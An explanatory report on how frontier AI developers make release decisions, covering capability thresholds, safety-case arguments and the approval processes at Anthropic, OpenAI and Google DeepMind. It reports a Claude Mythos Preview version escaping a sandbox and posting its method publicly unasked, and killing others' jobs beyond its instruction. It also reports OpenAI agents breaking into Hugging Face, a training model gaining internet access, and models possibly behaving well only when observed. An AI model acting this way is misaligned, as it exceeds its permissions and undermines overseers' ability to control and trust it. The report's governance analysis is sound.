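# How AI Developers Decide to Release a Model, and How the Decision Fails When It Rests on Human Judgement

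## The release decision and the terms used to describe it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Only a few companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before one of these companies offers a new model to the public, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone with authority approves or refuses the launch. AI developers mostly set their own limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation, by contrast, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

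A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions. A sign-off is the recorded approval of a person answerable for the decision. The fourth commitment of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, contains a gate. Companies that sign the code must set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model.

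### One model from training to general release

Suppose a developer is training a model named Heron. Heron consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The engineers occasionally save a snapshot of the weights and test it. At this stage the developer can still undo nearly everything by halting the run, going back to an earlier snapshot or deleting the weights. Nobody outside will notice unless someone has stolen a copy of the weights.

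The tests help the developer judge whether Heron has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. If Heron does badly enough on tests of that ability, the developer can record a rule-out, a finding that the model has not reached the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers would stop release or further development when a model reaches a threshold, while others would apply a particular standard of safeguards.

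Next the developer builds Heron into a product by adding an interface, content filters and perhaps a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this step system integration. Results from the bare model may not apply to the product, since a model with tools can do more than the same model without them.

Internal deployment is the stage when the company's own staff, the first people to use Heron in earnest, use it to write code and run experiments. The developer can cut off access in minutes, but it cannot undo what Heron has already done with the access that staff gave it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, gives two examples from early internal versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, it ended everyone's similar jobs as well. In a test of whether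 it could break out of a sealed computer, it succeeded and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Outsiders usually see little of this stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of it as limited, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent.

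Suppose the staff find nothing alarming, and the developer offers Heron to fifty firms that defend computer networks. The weights stay on the developer's servers and the firms send in requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the work of Toby Shevlane, the researcher who named this arrangement structured access. The developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access, but it cannot retrieve what the firms have learned or the answers they have saved. Anthropic took this route in 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and then widened the programme to roughly 200. In June it gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Anthropic said it did so because the safeguards had become robust enough, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for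 public use* (2026).

General release lets anyone with an account use Heron. The developer can still withdraw it later. For example, Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* notes that access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, after an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic restored access on July 1, as Lawfare reported in October 2026. But before Heron is withdrawn, a rival may have used its outputs to train another model, which would keep working after the withdrawal. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic was still working to prevent it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

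Developers of open-weight models let users download the weights and run the model on their own machines, usually without releasing the training code or data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Nobody can revoke such a release, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as especially important. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends widening access gradually before publishing the weights, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and adjust its safeguards while it still controls the model. Developers differ widely in how long they wait to publish the weights. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, whereas the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to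 its Kimi K3 at once and published the weights eleven days later.

The release decision is a series of decisions about who gets which version, with what safeguards. Each decision makes the release harder to reverse. Developers record their reasoning in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a particular launch and covers the new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report assesses the total risk from all the developer's models, given their safeguards, and comes out on its own schedule.

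### The two errors a gate can make

A developer can err by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. The harm from a dangerous release may be large and, as Heron's progress shows, partly irreversible. Holding back a safe model also does harm, though this seems minor by comparison because the developer can always release it next month. When Fable 5 came out, Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability in the hands of only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. Network defenders who lack the model keep missing flaws that it would have found, and those missed flaws are hard to count.

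Withholding a model also achieves less when someone else releases a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes this point about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and so shortened any advantage that an American developer could gain by withholding a similar one. The effect depends on whether the user can run the substitute. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so an attacker without such equipment can download the model but not use it. Withholding Heron may therefore delay an amateur for a long time but hardly delay a well-funded state.

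A released model's safeguards can make the same two errors. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with classifiers, programs that screen requests, which it knew would block some harmless ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, Anthropic explained that it wanted a wider safety margin. Two months later, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2, with safeguards it described as equally robust. A developer that only makes its gate stricter or laxer swaps one error for the other. To make both rarer, it has to get better at telling dangerous models and requests from safe ones.

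### Avoidable errors and bad luck

An avoidable error is a wrong decision that the organisation could have prevented by using information it had or could easily have obtained. Such errors deserve more blame than other wrong decisions. Suppose Heron turns out to help people write destructive computer viruses. If a tester had reported this and a manager launched anyway, the error was avoidable. If the organisation could only have discovered it by letting millions of people use the model for a year, the decision may have been reasonable despite the bad outcome.

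*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists ways in which testing can fail to prevent harm: a capability may go undetected, people may misunderstand a finding, or other priorities may override an accurate result. Overriding an accurate result is the clearest kind of avoidable error, since the company already had the information. A misunderstanding is usually avoidable too, if a colleague could have read the result correctly and nobody asked. Whether a company could reasonably have detected a missed capability depends on how much time and money the missing test would have taken, and there is no sharp line between a reasonable amount and too much. A two-day test is reasonable given the possible catastrophe, but a year-long trial is not, at least for a company whose competitors launch every few months.

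The outcome of a release is a poor guide to how well the developer made the decision. A developer that skips a two-day test and releases a harmless model has made the right decision by luck, but its record will look the same as that of a developer that ran the test and released a harmless model.

Real cases are often mixed. Before giving staff wide use of Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments, found no sign of coherent hostile goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Part of this was hard to foresee, because the behaviour was rare and the automated tester could not convincingly imitate the very long working sessions in which it arose. But monitoring during training had already found loosely similar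 rule-breaking, and Anthropic later concluded that the 24-hour review had not sufficiently tested those long sessions, which worried staff most. It now plans to rehearse the review on earlier snapshots of the model. A rehearsal would probably take little work, but it is unclear whether one would have exposed the worst behaviour.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer that wants to justify a release can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that the argument starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. A developer that finds no danger must also explain why its search would have found one if it existed. Because a safety case covers only the stated use, a case for release to fifty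 vetted firms does not cover release to the general public.

The usual classification of the arguments comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates it with the problem of showing that a robber will not steal a diamond.

In an **inability** argument, the developer argues that the model could not do the harm even with no restrictions on it. Nobody can safely test whether Heron can build a biological weapon, so a red team, people whose job is to think like an attacker, works out how someone might use Heron to build one and designs harmless proxy tasks that any such plan would require. The developer then trains Heron on worked examples of the tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and checks that it still fails. The developer can measure Heron's score, but people must judge whether the proxies really are necessary steps, whether the training brought out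 everything Heron can do, and whether the red team's plans were about as good as a real attacker's. They must also judge how much users will improve the model after release by building better software around it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, for example a model that fails even at easier versions of the task.

A developer that makes a **control** argument concedes that the model might be capable of the harm but claims that safeguards would stop it. The developer assumes that users, and perhaps the model itself, will try the best plan available to them, and has a red team attempt such plans against the safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board. This result is also a measurement, but it takes judgement to estimate from it what a far larger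 number of users will find over the following months.

In a **trustworthiness** argument, the developer maintains that the model could do the harm but would not try. The evidence is good behaviour across many tests, but the world differs from the tests. Rare inputs may trigger behaviour that no tester saw, and a model might behave well only while it is being observed. There is some evidence for this last concern. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Someone has to decide how far to discount good behaviour from a model that may suspect it is being tested.

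Finally, the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond. This is **deference**, reliance on the word of credible advisers. Clymer and colleagues had AI advisers in mind, and compared consulting them to the way regulators rely on human experts. In 2024 they thought existing systems fell far short of the credibility required. The developer has to judge whether the adviser is competent and honest. When a company's engineers say that in their opinion Heron cannot do their jobs, the company is making an inability argument based on opinion instead of a test score, not a deference argument in this sense.

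Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue first from inability, then from control, trustworthiness and finally deference as models grew stronger. In practice, a developer can combine several of these arguments for one release. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mainly on safeguards meant to prevent the model from helping with known biological weapons, while arguing that it still could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop new ones.

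### When tests stop settling the question

Inability arguments work well while models fail the evaluations. An evaluation is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer shows what they cannot do. Developers can then no longer use it to rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the tasks are only proxies. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and applied the safeguards as though the model had crossed it. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because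 the test appeared to be saturated.

Treating a threshold as crossed is sensible when the safeguards exist and impose little burden. When they are burdensome or nobody has built them, the developer has a strong reason to want to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but no test can do this, so the developer must rely on opinion. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview system card that its assessments of model capabilities "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". Many of its most objective tests were saturated, so it had turned to trends in performance, which it called very noisy, and to reports from staff who used the model, which it called not necessarily reliable.

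The difficulty remained seven months and several models later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card that Anthropic published in November, called Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a great deal of data and then people decide how they feel about it. Mowshowitz thought most of the decisions were good and agreed that the model had not reached the threshold for new biological weapons. But he could not find out how high the numbers would have had to be for Anthropic to decide that it had.

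## How leading developers' approval processes work

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each publish a document on how they intend to handle catastrophic risks from their models. Outside assessors call these documents frontier safety frameworks, though their titles vary. The evaluation group METR compared such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share many parts, including conditions for halting development, a schedule for evaluations and some form of oversight. They differ more in their rules on who writes the assessment, who criticises it, who makes the decision and who can overrule it. These rules determine whose opinion settles whether a model is dangerous when the tests no longer can.

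### Anthropic: from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, under rules it replaced within weeks. Specialist teams each tested the model in one area, such as biological weapons or automated AI research, and reported whether it had reached the capability threshold for that area. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, whose job is to find weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, then criticised the reports. The decision belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy.

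Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. Specialists therefore had to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a model had dangerous capabilities. If they could rule those capabilities out, the launch could go ahead with the existing safeguards. Otherwise, Anthropic needed to have stronger ones ready.

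On February 24, Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which drops the promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers do. Anthropic argued that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the others to set the pace. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

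The new policy therefore lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists can differ widely. Anthropic thinks that once models can automate AI research, every developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider could not use them to cause a catastrophe, and should have controls that bind even its chief executive. Anthropic's own list for that threshold consists of ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and published reports.

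A few conditional pledges to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong safety argument. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments and its own precautions are worse than theirs. The policy does not commit Anthropic either way when rivals are close behind and careless, which is the case that worries the company.

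The decision-makers also now read a different document, a risk report, which covers some internal models as well as the public ones and must explain why the benefits justify the overall risk. The thresholds remain, and the report must discuss whether a model has crossed any, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

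This is a reasonable response to saturated tests, since a bare yes or no hides how close the call was. But outsiders will find it harder to hold Anthropic to the new rules. Under the old ones, they could ask whether the company had put the promised safeguards in place for a given threshold. It is much less clear how anyone would show that a company was wrong to judge that the benefits exceeded the risks.

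### Anthropic's process in its current form

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since then. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, appears to be the current version.

Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months. They ask colleagues for criticism and usually consult trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree. After deciding, the two inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little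 to the danger other companies' models already pose (the "marginal risk" argument).

Anthropic has loosened some of its review requirements and tightened others. In version 3.0, it promised criticism from "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.4 requires only comprehensive internal feedback, so Anthropic may still send a draft to its stress-testing team but no longer has to find critics who did not work on it. Anthropic used to share the full, unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance, but now shares it with at least 200 employees. It explained that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

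The thresholds have also changed. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for automated AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This is a demanding standard because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. In July, Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold while overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

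Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, belonged to Anthropic and was ready midway between two periodic reports. Anthropic would have to publish a separate risk analysis only if it judged Heron significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it had already analysed. If Heron was for internal use only, Anthropic would have 30 days to publish after deciding that the model posed significantly greater risks. The policy sets out steps for the periodic reports, namely drafting, criticism, joint approval and notice to the board, but for a launch between reports it specifies only that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions.

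An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the two decision-makers followed every step but misjudged the risk has no formal appeal.

### OpenAI: a group that advises and a chief executive who decides

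OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release or, for self-improvement, tighter security. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development.

An assessment begins when a new or changed model could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. If Heron were OpenAI's, staff would run automated tests on it, each with a preset score suggesting that a model may have reached a threshold. The results would go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group could find that Heron had reached a threshold, find that it had not, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies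 and testing by outsiders. The scores do not bind the group, which judges all the evidence together, including how good the tests were.

If Heron has reached High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends the launch, asks for more testing or calls for better safeguards.

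The group only advises, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's wording, cannot "filibuster".

At OpenAI, only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The board's power to reverse a decision is less useful after a launch, which can only be partly undone. OpenAI's framework does not oblige the chief executive to wait for the board, and Anthropic's decision-makers likewise inform their board after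 they have approved a report.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements on grounds of marginal risk if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly that it is lowering them and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's rule is stricter about approval, which must come from both the board and the Trust, but OpenAI's sets a stricter limit on how far standards may fall.

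### What happened when a model reached the top threshold

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had concluded this the night before from test results and expert assessments. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

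A separate incident in July added to the pressure, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at that point. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) changed the finding from "cannot rule out" to a judgement that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking.

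OpenAI had been working on the protections for about four weeks, so the two days were less hasty than they sound. A bigger problem is that its framework specified no Critical safeguards to measure them against. The 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified such safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model needed them. Instead, it worked out the safeguards during those same four weeks. In August it promised a revised framework, but it does not seem to have published one by early December.

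The threshold led OpenAI to stop some valuable work and add monitoring that, by its own estimate, used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But OpenAI could end the halt by deciding for itself what safeguards were enough, so the rule constrained it less than the word "halt" suggests.

### OpenAI's two newer documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, restates the company's process in the terms of Californian and European law. It adds loss of control and, more tentatively, harmful manipulation to the risks that OpenAI assesses. It also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework is about much larger harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

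Under this framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This helps later reviewers recognize when new information should reopen the decision. The document does not redefine the decision roles and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach.

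OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. A model must therefore now pass a review before OpenAI's own staff start using it for practical work. In the research stage, the company relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet. Once staff or customers give the model access to real systems, safety depends more on the model behaving well. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its safety standards required more time.

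The statement is vaguer than the 2025 framework about who decides. Under the statement, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas the framework has the group review every covered deployment. Someone needs the authority to stop work at the research stage. In September, a model in training exploited a network flaw to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement.

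### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached one of these levels. It also reviews one before large-scale internal use if the level concerns the ability to do advanced AI research. Google's internal governance bodies decide whether the case is adequate. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found it unclear which of these bodies could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

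| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | The calendar (every 3–6 months), or a model that Anthropic judges to be significantly more capable or risky | A launch or change that might reach a threshold not yet covered by safeguards; since November, each move to a new stage | A model nearing or reaching a critical capability level |
| Who writes it | In-house experts | Staff; the framework names no team | Staff |
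| Who criticises it | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, which may ask for outside opinions | Internal governance bodies; no independent audit |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can overrule or block | The board and the Trust, if the case relies on marginal risk | The board | Unclear |
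| What the company publishes | System cards, and risk reports with redactions | System cards and a summary of its reasoning | Model cards, its equivalent of system cards |

Meta has recently published more about how it identifies risks and how those risks could lead to harm, but the Future of Life Institute still wanted it to set measurable thresholds and arrange audits. The institute found no procedure at xAI that links a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Without such a procedure, a company can cross a threshold and not have to do anything.

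### How outside assessors score these rules

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies for the risk-management organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

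The part of the study closest to launch decisions is risk governance. The median score there was 20%, while a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in the study. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it was prepared to accept.

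These percentages rate companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, so they can understate or overstate how careful a company is. The benchmark comes from a risk-management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed with colleagues, so some of the shortfall reflects disagreement about what a framework should contain. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 34% applies to the old version.

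The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
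| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |

None of these grades is specifically about launch decisions. The governance grade, for instance, also covers the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's recommendations address those decisions more directly. It wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic to restore the pause commitments it gave up in version 3. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such commitments.

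The two studies both rank Anthropic first and find shortcomings even among the leading developers. But both are based on many of the same public documents and on a preference for numerical limits and independent audits, so a reader who doubts the value of such limits and audits will not learn much from the agreement.

### The case for leaving it to judgement

Some of the developers' reasons for keeping their rules loose come from experience. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of testing every three months. The company found that this pushed teams to test often instead of improving the tests, so it lengthened the interval in 2024. It also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

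OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out of models. If so, a low score isn't enough to clear a model for release, and somebody has to judge how much more the model could do than the test showed. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty.

These are good reasons to leave open what evidence the decision-makers should look at, but not who decides. However fast the tests change, a company can appoint critics who did not write the report and tell its board about a disputed launch beforehand. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance may have been so wide because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, while people are still inventing much of the risk analysis.

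Anthropic argues that a company that binds itself tightly may only hand the lead to a competitor that does not. This argument does bear on who should decide. But every developer can say the same about the others, and if several measure their own risk against their rivals', they can all lower their standards together. Anthropic seems to see the problem. It wrote in its February policy that developers may hold very different views of what a good risk assessment is. It also wrote that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate, which makes its present policy a stopgap by its own standard.

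### What the law adds

Legislators have so far mostly required developers to have rules and follow them, but have let developers decide much of what those rules say. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. It must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. For each covered model, OpenAI also writes a report, which it updates if it has reasonable grounds to think its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. It checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and it may skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

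California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation. The fine is small next to the revenue from a successful model. The law also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because these are harder to enforce. For example, a court can't find that a company violated its framework by skipping a measure it only said it "may consider".

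The US federal government has intervened more directly. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. As Lawfare recounted in October, the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But also in June, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that kept Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market from June 12 to July 1. The directive came within days of Fable 5's general release and, as the Future of Life Institute notes, cited national security. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analyst concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

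Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework provides for a government veto like this one, so a model can pass every internal review and still be taken off the market within a week. Such a veto could correct a company's bad judgement, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does because they do not know what standard officials apply. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

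OpenAI has also agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to independent assessments of its safety controls. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the first assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI has promised them deep access to its models, training data and staff so that they can investigate and publish their findings. ITPro does not mention any power for the assessors to stop a launch.

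## How a safety case argues that a model may be released

Whoever approves a launch relies on an argument that other people have written. A safety case sets out that argument step by step, so that a critic can object to a particular step. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recounts how engineers developed the method in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

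### Claims, warrants and evidence

The structure of a safety case comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s analysed arguments that make a conclusion likely without proving it. A claim is a statement that may be true or false. Evidence is an observation, such as a test result. A warrant is the reason why the evidence supports the claim. To write a safety case, developers start with one top claim about the whole system and break it into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence.

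Suppose Heron's developer wants to sell the model as a coding assistant that edits customers' code and runs commands. One worry is that someone with no hacking skills will use it to break into a company's network. A small safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Selling Heron as a coding assistant will not enable people without hacking skills to break into well-defended company networks |
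| Sub-claim about attackers | Such people could break in only if Heron did the whole job for them |
| Evidence | Records of past attacks, and the opinion of the developer's security staff |
| Sub-claim about Heron | Heron cannot do the whole job |
| Evidence | Heron tried to break into 20 practice networks and failed every time |
| Warrant for using the test | The practice networks are no harder to break into than real ones, and the testers gave Heron every advantage a customer could |

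If both sub-claims are true, the top claim follows. The step from "failed 20 times" to "cannot" is much less secure, and it depends entirely on the warrant. Writers easily leave warrants out because they find them obvious. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise one published template for AI safety cases for attaching evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between.

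Now suppose an engineer reads the test script and notices that the testers stopped every attempt after an hour, whereas customers can leave Heron running overnight. This is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. The 20 results are still accurate, but they no longer show that Heron cannot do the job, so the top claim has lost its support, though it may still be true. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at the University of Bielefeld, wrote in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that some systems turn out to be safe even though the argument for their safety has many flaws.

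The developer can respond in three ways, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes for a similar case. The first is to defeat the defeater, by running the tests overnight and finding that Heron still fails. The second is to mitigate the problem, perhaps by ending every session after an hour, though a customer might save the work and start again, which would be a new defeater. The third is to accept the problem as a residual doubt and launch anyway. If the doubt is significant and the developer can neither remove nor reduce it, the safety case has failed.

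### What Assurance 2.0 adds

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter version of the method that distinguishes two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, as the one-hour limit does. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of Heron breaking into a real network.

In many safety cases, the sub-claims only make the claim above them likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want the sub-claims to guarantee that claim wherever possible. If a developer argues that Heron is safe because the developer has dealt with four hazards, the safety case therefore also needs a claim that there are no other hazards, and evidence for it. Until the developer has that evidence, it should insert a placeholder that admits the gap.

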